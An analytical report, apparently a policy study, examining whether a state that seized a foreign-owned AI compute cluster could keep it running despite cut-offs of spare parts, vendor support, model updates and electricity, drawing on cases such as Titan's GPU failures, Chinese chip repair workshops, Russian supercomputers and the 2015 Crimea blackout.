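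The cause was a manufacturing fault, brought out by heat and age, on the card that held the GPU. By then Nvidia no longer made the card, but Oak Ridge eventually obtained enough old stock and newly made cards to replace 9,500 GPUs by July 2017.

A seized two-year-old cluster with a similar fault would have about 55% of its chips left after three years if it lost 1% a year for the first six months and 23% a year after that. This is a pessimistic estimate, because it treats Titan's worst period as permanent.

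Some old hardware fails more slowly. *DumpsterCluster* reported eight hardware failures in a year, including network cards and CPUs, on a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs. That is 6.25 failures per 100 GPUs. But the operators had tested and sorted the GPUs first, which a host could not do with chips it had already seized.

A host could also limit the disruption from ageing chips by choosing which jobs they run. Zimmer and colleagues steered large jobs towards Titan's newer GPUs and small jobs towards the older ones. They estimated that a job on 4,000 nodes would run for 11 hours between failures on old GPUs and 57 hours on new ones.

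### Could another part run out first?

A server also needs network cards, cables, power supplies and cooling. If operators cannibalise broken servers for parts, the supply of each kind of part shrinks at its own rate, and whichever runs short first limits the number of complete servers.

Estimates of how quickly network links fail vary widely. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites an illustration in which each link lasts five years on average. At that rate, 20% a year, half the links would have failed after 3.5 years, long before half the chips. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of links failed each month, or 0.7% a year. At that rate, links would outlast the chips even at the lowest chip attrition rate, 1% a year.

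Chips and their memory also appear to be the main problem in counts of interruptions. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 36 of 678 interruptions to network switches and cables, 30 to solid-state drives and only 2 to cooling. In ByteDance figures reproduced by Lablup, network cards that dropped out caused 5.7% of faults and optical cables caused 0.9%. Neither list counts power supplies separately.

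Cooling faults may be rare partly because operators maintain the equipment. Cheyenne, an American supercomputer that used ordinary processors, ran from January 2017 to December 2023, according to NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA*. Near the end, faulty coolant connectors were spraying water. Data Center Dynamics' *US government puts retired Cheyenne supercomputer up for auction* quotes the sale listing, which put node failures at about 1% over the last six months. The operators left the connectors alone because they judged that fixing them would do more harm than the expected node failures. Cheyenne therefore lost few nodes during six months of limited maintenance, but the same leaks might have ruined it over several years.

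Pumps, power supplies and standard cables are also easier to replace than accelerators, since more countries make them. A host would be most vulnerable to shortages of parts that fit only one manufacturer's rack.

### Why can one broken part stop a large training run?

A cluster can keep nearly all its chips and still be hard to use for training a large model. Any fault stops the whole job, so larger jobs stop more often. If each of 100,000 links lasts five years on average, one fails every 26 minutes.

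According to Salpekar and colleagues, a restart begins with finding a replacement server, which can take five minutes unless some are standing by. The system then reconnects the GPUs, which takes 17 seconds for 16,000 of them but about 200 seconds for 98,000. Finally, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

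Frequent checkpoints reduce the work that has to be repeated after a failure, but saving them takes time. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives an example where saving to remote storage took 30 to 40 minutes every three hours, about a fifth of the total time.

The host's easiest remedy is to run smaller jobs. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95–97% of its time training, compared with 44% for a job on 100,000 GPUs with ordinary recovery. At those rates, the larger job does only about 1.4 times as much work with three times as many chips. A host without Meta's better recovery software would lose little by training on a third of the cluster and using the rest for something else.

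Even a badly interrupted training run can succeed. Meta finished training its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s despite more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that dealing with failures took 56% of the training time.

Parts that slow down without failing may be harder to handle, because they often trigger no alarm. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which slow components affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by 35% on average. Ferrero and colleagues simulated jobs with degraded network links and found that rerouting traffic around them could make training up to five times faster. A host with good engineers could therefore recover much of this loss without new parts.

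### Could the host buy smuggled chips?

A cut-off also fails if replacements arrive illegally. The best evidence comes from China, where smugglers have supplied advanced chips despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The total through 2025 had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million).

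The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI combined two methods, one that scales up known cases of diverted chips and one that multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales. Other evidence also points to a large trade:

- CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, found 132 online listings for controlled chips in China. They implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the report calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.
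- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares trade records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, which recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
- C4ADS (2026), a study of six months of government records, concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

Replacing every chip the example cluster lost would take 1,000 to 9,000 chips a year, or about 0.4% to 3% of the estimated flow into China in 2025. One broker in Epoch AI's list of cases, known as "Mike", handled 4,800 H100s, more than a year's losses at the middle rate. The chips resold for about $230 million, or $48,000 each. At that price, 4,000 replacements a year would cost roughly $190 million, which a government that had seized a cluster worth billions could probably afford.

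Smugglers also move complete servers, which contain many other parts a host would need. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the October 2026 arrest of a Californian business owner whom prosecutors accuse of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Investigators in such cases worked from shipping and payment records months or years after the chips had left.

But China is a favourable case for smugglers. It has a huge market and dozens of established dealers, and selling controlled chips there is not illegal. A smaller state that had just seized an international cluster would attract much closer attention, and it would need parts that fit its machines. Loose GPU cards would not repair a GB300 tray, and a complete liquid-cooled rack is presumably harder to hide than a few servers. The state could still install smuggled servers alongside the seized ones and run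 separate jobs on them.

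## What is lost when the vendor's engineers and updates are withdrawn?

A host with plenty of spare parts would still need people who could diagnose and repair faults. The cluster's suppliers normally do much of this work through vendor support, which includes engineers, repairs, diagnostic tools, firmware and software updates.

An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted chips without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story. But Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage the practice, and Chinese buyers have continued to buy smuggled chips despite the warning.

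Some kinds of support would end on the day of the cut-off, while the effects of losing others might take months or years to appear:

| Support | Stops at once | Gets worse slowly | Keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault diagnosis | Advice from the maker's engineers | Unexplained faults accumulate | Error codes and installed diagnostic tools |
| Return and repair | Warranty replacements | The number of complete servers falls | Every part that has not yet broken |
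| Firmware and drivers | Fixes for new bugs | Security holes accumulate, and new programs stop matching old drivers | The installed versions |
| Network and cooling service | Visits from the makers' technicians | Pumps, coolant and optical parts deteriorate | The equipment, if local staff maintain it |
| Licensed software | Programs that check a licence server abroad | Fixed-term licences run out | Open-source software and permanent licences |
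| Remote management by a cloud operator | Logins, job scheduling and repair orders that run through the operator's systems | Very little, since most of the loss is immediate | The hardware, once the host installs other management software |

### What would the host notice first?

A host that seized a cloud company's cluster would probably notice the loss of remote management first. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators that relied on the operator's own systems to handle broken servers. When software on the cluster found a broken server, it opened a ticket with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure's internal software then took the machine out of use, started the repair and moved the work to a healthy machine.

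After a seizure, Microsoft could end all of this by closing the connection. The accelerators would still work unless someone had built in a way to disable them, but the host would have to take over the servers and install its own management software. Free software exists for this purpose, and Microsoft has published the source code of the platform that *SIGMA* describes.

Licences can cause trouble almost as quickly. Lablup reports that nobody renewed the GPU licences on its South Korean B200 cluster after a hardware replacement. The affected servers could not rejoin the pool, which left too few for a training job that needed 60, so automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators eventually switched to floating licences, which can move between machines. A host under a cut-off could not buy new licences and would have to crack the software or find a substitute.

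Diagnosis would get worse more gradually. Nvidia's error codes and their standard remedies are public, but many faults don't produce a useful code. An error code immediately identified the server and the time of the fault in only ten of the 21 failures Lablup examined on the South Korean cluster. A chip maker's engineers may recognise an obscure fault because another customer had it last month, while an isolated host would have only its own experience to draw on.

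A cluster that does the same job every day can run for years on old firmware and drivers, although its security would suffer. Updates matter more when the host wants to run something new. When the South Korean cluster was new, for example, some programs failed to compile because Triton, a tool for writing GPU code, did not yet support the cluster's version of Nvidia's software.

Updates are files, so they are also much easier to smuggle than chips. To keep them from the host, Nvidia would have to withhold them from every customer who might pass on a copy. The host's engineers could fix some driver bugs themselves. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs* notes that Nvidia began opening the source code of its kernel driver in May 2022, although much of what makes its GPUs useful is in separate software such as CUDA.

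Manufacturers have tried to make cooling and power equipment easy to service. Lenovo Press describes a GB300 rack whose trays technicians can remove without draining the coolant. The server maker Supermicro offers a GB200 rack with two pumps that technicians can replace while the rack is running, and with power shelves that can supply about twice what the rack draws. These are sales claims, but they suggest that trained local technicians could do much of the routine work.

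Shared cooling equipment could be a bigger problem. ServeTheHome shows a single cooling unit that can serve more than ten 72-GPU racks. If a fully loaded unit failed and the host had no backup, more than 720 working GPUs would have to stop.

### How much does new hardware depend on its maker?

The host would need the most help with newly released hardware. *SIGMA* describes a cluster of just over 1,600 accelerators, an early product from an unnamed maker, that at first suffered 5.5 disruptions a day. Jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for a median of 2.7 hours before something failed, and many jobs failed within 20 minutes, before training began.

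Some of these faults were undocumented, so monitoring tools that worked on older hardware missed them. The software was also unreliable. One bug in the vendor-specific code caused errors in the calculation that adjusts a model during training. Such errors are hard to find because training may continue despite them, and engineers cannot easily tell whether the hardware, software or model design is at fault. A numerical bug in the same part of the software took four days to diagnose.

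Microsoft's engineers made the cluster far more reliable in about five months:

| Measure | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest large job without a failure | 24 hours | 80 hours |
| Average time to resume a stopped job | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| Hardware failures handled without a person | 43% | 98% |
| Share of accelerator time available for use | 86% | 98% |

One team tested servers before giving them work, wrote software to identify new kinds of fault, and automated restarts. Over 12 weeks, the team also doubled training speed from about 10% to 21% of the theoretical maximum, partly by using the vendor's optimised code. It then trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 2,048 accelerators.

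Most of the improvement in reliability came from the operator's own work, which weakens the case for relying on a cut-off. But Microsoft still needed outside help with repairs. Returning a faulty server to use took 116 hours at first and about 12 by the end. Finding the fault and testing the server took about 56 of those hours in March and five in July. The rest was presumably spent mostly on servicing, since *SIGMA* identifies outside servicing schedules as the main bottleneck in repairs. If a host could neither repair a part nor buy another, the server would stay out of use.

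A cut-off would therefore hurt most in a cluster's first few months. A government planning a seizure could wait until the owners had fixed the early problems, and would then inherit their settings and workarounds with the machines. Few governments have engineers as capable as Microsoft's, and even Microsoft needed the vendor's software libraries before it could start.

### What can operators handle themselves?

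The South Korean cluster used better-known Nvidia hardware, and training jobs on 60 of its 63 servers occupied the cluster about 97% of the time. Its operators achieved this largely by keeping slow or faulty servers out of large jobs and restarting training after failures, both of which a host could do without Nvidia.

Only four of the management software's 12 series of automatic restart attempts got training going again. Most of the failed series involved software or network faults that another restart could not fix. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic restarts worked, compared with 3.3 hours when people handled the recovery. Some manual recoveries took much longer because the failure happened at night or over a weekend.

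One of the worst problems appeared when the training job grew to 60 servers. Loading the data took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes, although tests on two to four servers had shown nothing wrong. SK Telecom, the model developer Upstage, Lablup, Nvidia Korea and the storage company VAST Data ran the cluster together, and none could explain the delay from its own records. Once they compared records, they found that the job was making many small, scattered reads instead of the large continuous ones they had expected. Changes to the data files and the storage system cut the loading time to under eight minutes.

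If the host kept the settings it had seized, it might never face this sort of problem. The risk would be greater when it tried a new kind of job, because both Nvidia's and the storage company's engineers would be gone. Nvidia took part throughout the study, so the study cannot show how well the other four organisations would have managed without it.

### Can independent workshops repair the chips?

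Chinese workshops provide the best evidence on whether anyone else can do the manufacturer's repairs. In most countries, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It cannot legally do this in China for chips under a US export ban, although owning and repairing those chips is legal there. By July 2025, about a dozen small firms in China were repairing them, mostly H100s, according to BNN Bloomberg.

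One firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By July 2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, charging $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU, and had a test room with space for 256 servers. A second firm could repair up to 200 chips a month for about 10% of each chip's original price. The firms diagnosed memory faults, repaired circuit boards and fans, and replaced broken parts. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes shops that salvage components from dead boards, a very small-scale form of cannibalisation.

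Together, the two firms could handle up to 8,400 chips a year, about twice the 4,000 that the example cluster would lose in its first year at the middle attrition rate and nearly enough to cover losses at the high rate. Repairing 4,000 chips at the first firm's prices would cost $6 million to $11 million, compared with roughly $190 million for smuggled replacements.

BNN Bloomberg gives no success rate for the workshops, and some damage to the processor itself must be beyond repair. These firms also work in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, where parts and experienced technicians are easy to find. A smaller host might have no equivalent, but a GPU is small enough to post, so a friendly China could repair chips for such a host.

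Industry sources in the same article said that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If that were the average, the example cluster would need 20,000 to 50,000 repairs a year, far more than the two firms could manage and far above the attrition rates from Titan and Delta. The figures may be compatible, since a repair can be as simple as fixing a fan. The sources may also have been thinking of unusually worn chips, because some of those in China had run around the clock for years.

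This repair trade developed around H100s and A100s, so it is little evidence of whether Nvidia's 72-GPU racks could be repaired the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*, smugglers and their customers reportedly preferred eight-GPU servers to the racks because the servers were easier to move secretly.

Racks have reached China anyway. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports on documents that place a GB300 rack in a Shanghai data centre. Nvidia's chief executive had claimed that such systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle. A Chinese firm used the hardware as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), so the bank apparently expected it to hold its value without Nvidia's support. But the documents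 don't show how often the rack fails or who repairs it, and finding a fault in the connections among 72 GPUs is very different from fixing a circuit board.

### What happened to Russia's supercomputers?

Russia lost much of its foreign technical support in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. According to slides from the conference Russian Supercomputing Days (2022), major foreign manufacturers had suspended their work in Russia, technical support had ended, and customers could not get their usual hardware and software.

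The Tom's Hardware article *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* lists seven Russian machines in the world supercomputer rankings, all of which relied on Nvidia chips. The technology company Yandex owned three, Sberbank two, and Moscow State University and the telecoms company MTS one each. The fastest, Yandex's Chervonenkis, ranked 27th.

In August 2024, T-invariant's *Sanity Check* (2024) still found three Yandex machines and one Sberbank machine in the top hundred, the highest at 42nd. This is weak evidence that they were working well, because the ranking relies on speed tests that owners submit, and an old result can stay on the list for years. A machine that had lost a tenth of its GPUs could keep its place. The fall from 27th to 42nd also needn't mean that any Russian machine had got slower, since new foreign machines would have pushed the top one down anyway.

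Replacing and adding GPUs seems to have been harder than keeping the old machines on the list. ThePrint reported that Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, called graphics cards the hardest hardware to replace. Foreign parts still kept arriving, and The Insider traced server components from Taiwan, China and South Korea to Russian companies through shell firms that had no website or phone number.

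By July 2025, the Russian manufacturer RSC Group (2025) was presenting a liquid-cooled server with up to eight H100 or H200 GPUs. The server directly links its GPUs in pairs, whereas Nvidia's standard eight-GPU boards link all eight, so it would probably be slower at training large models. Still, a Russian company was able to design and offer a new server around chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell in Russia.

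Russian industry may have suffered more in chip manufacturing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) reports that American restrictions on the electronics manufacturer Angstrem made servicing much harder as early as 2016. But a chip factory is a poor comparison for a cluster, because it needs constant supplies of specialised materials as well as maintenance. The Russian supercomputers are a closer comparison, though these accounts give no measurements of their failure rates or downtime. The ranked machines were also built from ordinary servers, not 72-GPU racks.

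### Who would run the cluster?

Many of the people who understand a foreign-owned cluster work for its owner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that a data centre built by Microsoft in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated. It adds that a host government can require cloud companies to work with local partners and encourage them to share knowledge. A government that expected to seize the cluster could use such rules to train its own operators for years beforehand.

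Technicians who replace trays and cables would be the easiest to keep, since many already live nearby. Specialists in networking, storage and large training jobs would be harder to replace. Foreign specialists could go home, and some local ones might leave too. DFRLab's *Russia's digital tech isolationism* (2024) reports that at least 100,000 technologists had fled Russia by December 2022. Russia was large enough to keep its data centres running despite this, but a host with a few dozen qualified people could struggle if ten of them left. The host might force its engineers to stay, but an unwilling engineer could do a lot of damage.

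Automation affects how many specialists the host would need. At the early fault rate reported in *SIGMA*, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about 345 disruptions a day. If software handled 43% of them, as in March 2025, people would have to deal with nearly 200 a day. If it handled 98%, as in July, they would deal with about seven. A small team could manage that, but the software only gets the job running again on healthy hardware, so people would still have to repair the broken servers.

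AI systems already do part of the diagnosis. *SIGMA* describes three AI agents that search for the cause of a new fault. One proposes an explanation, such as a network problem. Another writes code to compare each server with its neighbours and its own past behaviour. The third judges whether the evidence is strong enough to stop searching. When they agree on which server is probably at fault, the platform isolates it and checks whether the job recovers. Other AI software then writes a rule for recognising the same fault in future.

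Language models also helped the team find two causes of slow training, unknown to its engineers, in the way servers cleared old data from memory. Fixing them raised average training speed from 85% to 98% of its peak. The team still found the models' accuracy unpredictable on specialised tasks. An AI assistant for the platform's users answered 88% of 90 test questions correctly, compared with 46% for a simpler version.

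Those results date from 2025, and newer models are much more capable. A host could run one on a few of the seized servers without the cluster owner's help. The AI could read logs, suggest tests and guide a less experienced technician through a repair. It could not supply a missing part or sign new firmware, and it might struggle with faults that only the manufacturer's confidential documents explain.

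### Does a seized model need its provider?

The cut-off could also cover the AI models themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so any version in a local data centre will fall behind without continued access to its provider. That is a good argument against relying on a seized model to compete with the world's best, but it does not mean the model would stop working.

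A trained model's weights do not wear out, so a model that could analyse satellite images or write software on the day of the seizure could do the same work five years later on the same machines. It would have no information about later events unless the host gave it documents or trained it further, and opponents might discover weaknesses that the provider would normally have fixed. An ageing model would still be useful for many police or military tasks.

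Phillips-Robins and colleagues also write that AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled. This is true for a country that rents a model over the internet, because the provider can end its access at any time. But a host that has a usable copy of the weights can keep using the model for as long as it has machines to run it. Owners who want a cut-off to work would therefore do better to keep the weights out of the host's reach than to rely on withholding updates.

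Even without the weights, the host could download a different model. Russian companies already build AI products on open Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download, and so do not need Western cloud services, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The Russia Program warns that this makes Russia more dependent on Beijing. A host might accept that dependence in return for a steady supply of newer models. The cluster's owners could not cut off that supply unless Chinese developers agreed to stop publishing the models.

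## Can electricity be withheld from a seized cluster?

A cluster can run for years without spare parts but stops within minutes without electricity, because its backup batteries usually last just long enough to start the generators. Withholding electricity would therefore work better than withholding parts, but the host state usually controls the supply. The state's partners can cut the power only if the electricity, the fuel or something the generators need comes from abroad.

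### Who controls the supply?

The answer depends on which of four arrangements the cluster uses:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the supply | How long the cluster could continue | Time to replace what is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's own grid | The host | Indefinitely, apart from equipment faults | Two years or more for a large transformer |
| Imported electricity | The neighbouring state | Minutes on batteries, then as long as generator fuel lasts | Days if another link is nearly finished, otherwise probably years |
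| On-site turbines with local fuel and servicing | The host, once it holds the site | Indefinitely, if local firms can make or obtain the parts | Two to five years for a large turbine |
| On-site turbines with imported fuel or foreign servicing | The fuel exporter, or more slowly the turbine maker | Days or weeks on stored fuel, perhaps years without servicing | Depends on finding another supplier |

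The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an example of a host with its own grid. The Abu Dhabi National Energy Company (Taqa) will own, run and maintain a 1-gigawatt gas plant at Al Dhafra, according to The National's *Taqa and Ewec to develop 1GW gas turbine plant in Abu Dhabi* (2025), and a Taqa subsidiary will build the grid connections. MEES, an energy newsletter, reports that the plant should open in 2027 and supply data centres, and that a state company will buy its output. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that UAE officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI infrastructure. If the UAE seized a cluster on this grid, the other partners would have no direct way to cut off its electricity.

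They might have more influence over the fuel. UAE Government's *Efforts to secure energy sources* describes the Dolphin pipeline, which brings about 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day from Qatar to customers in the UAE and Oman. In 2017, MEED's *Qatar will not halt Dolphin pipeline gas supply* put Dolphin's share of the gas used for UAE power generation at 30%. The UAE had joined an economic blockade of Qatar that year, which gave Qatar a reason to cut off the gas, but its foreign minister said that it would keep the gas flowing. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Dolphin gas was still helping to keep the UAE's network fully supplied, according to bne IntelliNews' *UAE restarts key gas plant as Hormuz disruption curbs LNG exports*.

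Even if Qatar had shut off the pipeline, a large cluster could probably have kept running. A 1-gigawatt plant that turns 38% of its fuel's energy into electricity burns roughly 0.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a tenth of what the pipeline carries. The UAE produces its own gas, so it could supply the cluster first and let other users bear the shortage.

A host that imported all its gas would be more exposed. It could prepare by storing diesel, which many gas turbines can also burn. A litre of diesel yields about 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so a 1-gigawatt cluster would need 6 million litres a day, or 180 million litres (1.1 million barrels) a month. That is far more than a data centre normally keeps, but a few large tanks at an oil terminal could hold a month's supply.

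### Could turbine makers stop the power?

Many data centres now generate electricity on site because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. After a seizure, the host would control this supply. But the turbines usually come from a handful of foreign companies, which could refuse to send parts and engineers. Plants on the host's own grid may have the same weakness. For example, MEED's *Ansaldo to supply Dhafra gas turbines* reports that the Al Dhafra plant's turbines will come from Italy.

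Withholding maintenance would work slowly, because large turbines commonly run for about 24,000 hours, or nearly three years of continuous running, before their hottest parts need a thorough inspection. The host might also hire an independent firm to service the turbines instead of the manufacturer. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) expects the current boom in orders to bring years of maintenance work to both manufacturers and independent firms.

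If a turbine broke, the host would struggle to buy another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report delivery times of two to three years or more for turbines of about 50 megawatts and above, and GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner. Waits have since grown. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) cites a Mitsubishi Power executive who spoke of waits of up to five years.

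Accounts of Siemens Energy's queue for gas turbines differ. A regional sales executive said in April 2026 that the company was filling orders for 2030–2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). In June, S&P Global reported that the company had no free slots until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. On either account, a host that ordered a large turbine after a seizure would wait a long time, even if the company were willing to sell. The host might do better to move a turbine from one of its other power stations.

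On-site generation also becomes harder as clusters grow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it works well for hundreds of megawatts, but at gigawatt scale they expect problems with reliability, regulation and contractors who have never built anything so large. xAI's Colossus cluster in Tennessee is in the smaller range, with about 460 megawatts of gas turbines. As a counterexample, the research firm SemiAnalysis points to a 2.3-gigawatt on-site plant in Texas that OpenAI and Oracle ordered in October 2025, but the order does not show that the plant will run reliably.

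Because AI clusters need very steady power, operators often install more turbines than they use at any one time. With 1.3 gigawatts of turbines for a 1-gigawatt cluster, the host could lose 300 megawatts before it had to reduce the cluster's work, and it could use parts from the failed turbines to repair the others.

### What happened when Crimea lost its power?

Electricity is easiest to cut off when it is imported, and Crimea is an example of such a cut-off. Russia annexed the peninsula from Ukraine in March 2014, but Crimea still got most of its electricity from the Ukrainian mainland.

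On the night of 21–22 November 2015, explosions severed the last of the four power lines carrying electricity into Crimea. The lines had supplied 70–80% of the region's electricity, according to *Crimea is left without power* (2015), a paper from the Warsaw think tank OSW. The paper also gives the flow as 900–950 megawatts and the region's demand as 1,000–1,200 megawatts, which would make the share at least 75%. Nobody claimed responsibility for the explosions. Ukrainian activists, including Crimean Tatars, then kept repair crews away from the pylons.

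*Crimea Blackout May Speed Up Launch of Russian 'Power Bridge'* (Kozlowska, 2015) reports that Russian authorities declared a state of emergency and nearly 2 million people had to rely on generators. Hobson (2015) describes rolling blackouts in the largest towns and darkness elsewhere. Officials reduced water and heating in some areas. Residents of Crimea's capital, Simferopol, had electricity for 12 hours a day at first, then nine, then four by 27 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Electricity Hours Reduced From 12 to 4 Per Day* (2015). A cluster on the four-hour schedule would have run for a sixth of the day.

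Russia connected an undersea cable from its own territory to Crimea on 2 December, after an 11-day blackout. The Moscow Times' *Russia Restores Crimea Power Supplies* (2015) reports that the cable carried up to 200 megawatts, with another 200 due by 20 December, and that mobile gas turbines were also running. Russia's energy minister said this would cover up to 90% of Crimea's needs. A week earlier, OSW had cited Russian estimates that the first stage of the link and local generation would together cover about 70%, and had called even those estimates optimistic.

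Eleven days understates how long a replacement takes, because Russia had already planned to open the first stage in December 2015. The blackout at most sped up the last few weeks of work. The first cable came into use about 21 months after the annexation, and Russia had promised complete independence from Ukrainian power only by May 2016, 26 months after the annexation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that typical interstate power lines in India take 30 to 36 months to build.

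Russia annexed Crimea before securing electricity for it. A government planning to seize a cluster could secure the power first, by finishing a second power line or parking mobile turbines nearby, and present this as ordinary grid improvement.

Cutting off electricity can also hurt the supplier. OSW judged that Kyiv did not want a long blockade because Russia could respond with economic pressure, and Moscow soon talked about withholding coal from Ukraine. States do sometimes cut off a neighbour's power deliberately, as South Korea did at Kaesong, a jointly run industrial park in North Korea. But unless the cluster had its own line, a partner that exports electricity to the host would have to be willing to black out the host's citizens too.

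### How much work could a cluster do with less power?

A partial power cut does much less damage than a total one. In December 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on just over 200 megawatts, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt cluster might have somewhat fewer than 500,000 chips. If it lost 300 megawatts, the host could switch off 30% of them and keep about 70% of the output.

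It could keep more by slowing the chips down. A faster chip needs a higher voltage, so its power use rises more steeply than its speed. In a common textbook approximation, the power spent on calculation rises with the cube of the speed. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of the power for each running chip is fixed and the other 70% follows the cube rule:

P = 0.3 + 0.7 × s³

If the cluster used 30% less power than normal, it would do only 17% less work.

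| Supply left | Output if the host only switches chips off | Output if it also slows chips down |
|---|---|---|
| 700 megawatts | 70% | 83% |
| 500 megawatts | 50% | 66% |
| 300 megawatts | 30% | 40% |

If 300 megawatts were left, keeping every chip on would use all of it for fixed power. The best choice in this model is to switch off a third of the chips and run the rest at 60% speed. Real chips have a minimum working voltage, so slowing them to low speeds would save less power than it does in the model. Still, losing 30% of its electricity would probably reduce the cluster's output less than three years of chip failures at 9% a year, which would leave 76% of the chips working.

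The host could also keep the cluster fully powered by taking electricity from other users. How disruptive this would be depends on the size of the country. In Crimea, 300 megawatts was enough for roughly half a million people, and a 1-gigawatt cluster would have needed nearly as much electricity as the entire peninsula. In a country that uses 20 gigawatts, 300 megawatts is 1.5% of demand, which officials could free up by asking a few factories to close when demand peaks.

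At commercial rates, the cluster would earn enough to outbid almost every other buyer of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earn nearly $200 million a month, or about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour, while American electricity costs 7.5 cents. But a seized cluster might have few paying customers, and a blackout costs a factory or hospital far more than the price of the electricity it goes without. The host would be limited mainly by how much hardship its citizens would accept to keep the cluster running.

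### How does withholding power differ from attacking the site?

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that an owner abroad may have little control over a site's power. Amazon says its data centres have redundant power and water connections so they can keep running in an emergency (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). When one of the UAE sites caught fire, the local fire department shut off both the outside supply and the generators. Amazon said at the time that it was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). The company later said it also had to repair the power and cooling systems.

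Withholding power leaves the machines intact, so the host can restart them if it finds another supply, and the owners can restart them if they recover the site. An attack may leave nothing for either side to restart. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data and resources held only in the part of its UAE network that included the burned site. The article also reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline.

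Blowing up power lines, as the saboteurs did in Ukraine, would leave the chips undamaged, but a government that did this inside the host's borders would still commit an act of war. Only a supplier that stops its own exports can cut the power without using force.

Efforts to protect clusters from attack may also make their power harder to cut. The UAE had planned a single AI campus of about 26 square kilometres outside Abu Dhabi. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the country is now planning a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground. Separate sites would probably have separate power connections, so one failure or act of sabotage would stop only some of the chips.

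### Who could use a single power switch?

Some proposals for international AI agreements would build the means of shutdown into the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight of them and describes a system in which every AI chip covered by an agreement sits in a monitored building. Inspectors have continuing access to the chips and can rerun declared jobs to check the results. Tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic help show what the chips are doing. If doubts remain, the operator can turn off the suspect hardware or, as a last resort, the whole building. Because all the chips are in one place, the operator can cut their power from a single point.

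Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient to stop a monitored facility from breaking an agreement. But they assess only technical feasibility, set aside conflicts over sovereignty, and don't settle who would operate the system. The question of who operates it is decisive after a seizure, because the host's soldiers would control the room with the switch and the host could expel the inspectors.

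An inspector might cut the power as the soldiers arrived, but the host could turn it back on. If the partners installed a switch they controlled from abroad, the host's electricians could disconnect the control line and wire around the switch. At 1 gigawatt this would take heavy equipment and perhaps days or weeks, though a national grid company knows how to do such work. A switch inside every chip would be much harder to bypass. A power switch on foreign soil would be out of the host's reach, but it would work only if the cluster's electricity came from there.

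To cause a longer stoppage, departing staff would have to disable something the host could not easily replace. The best candidates are probably the large transformers that reduce the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Makers build these to order, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average wait in North America at more than two years, with some buyers waiting five. Staff could ruin a transformer without damaging the chips. But the host might find a suitable replacement elsewhere on its grid, and if it expected sabotage, it would guard the transformers first.

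## How fast would a seized cluster fall behind newer ones?

Even if a host kept every chip powered and working, its share of the world's computing power would shrink because companies elsewhere keep installing more and better chips. That share would fall much faster than the cluster would lose computing power to wear.

### How fast are the largest clusters growing?

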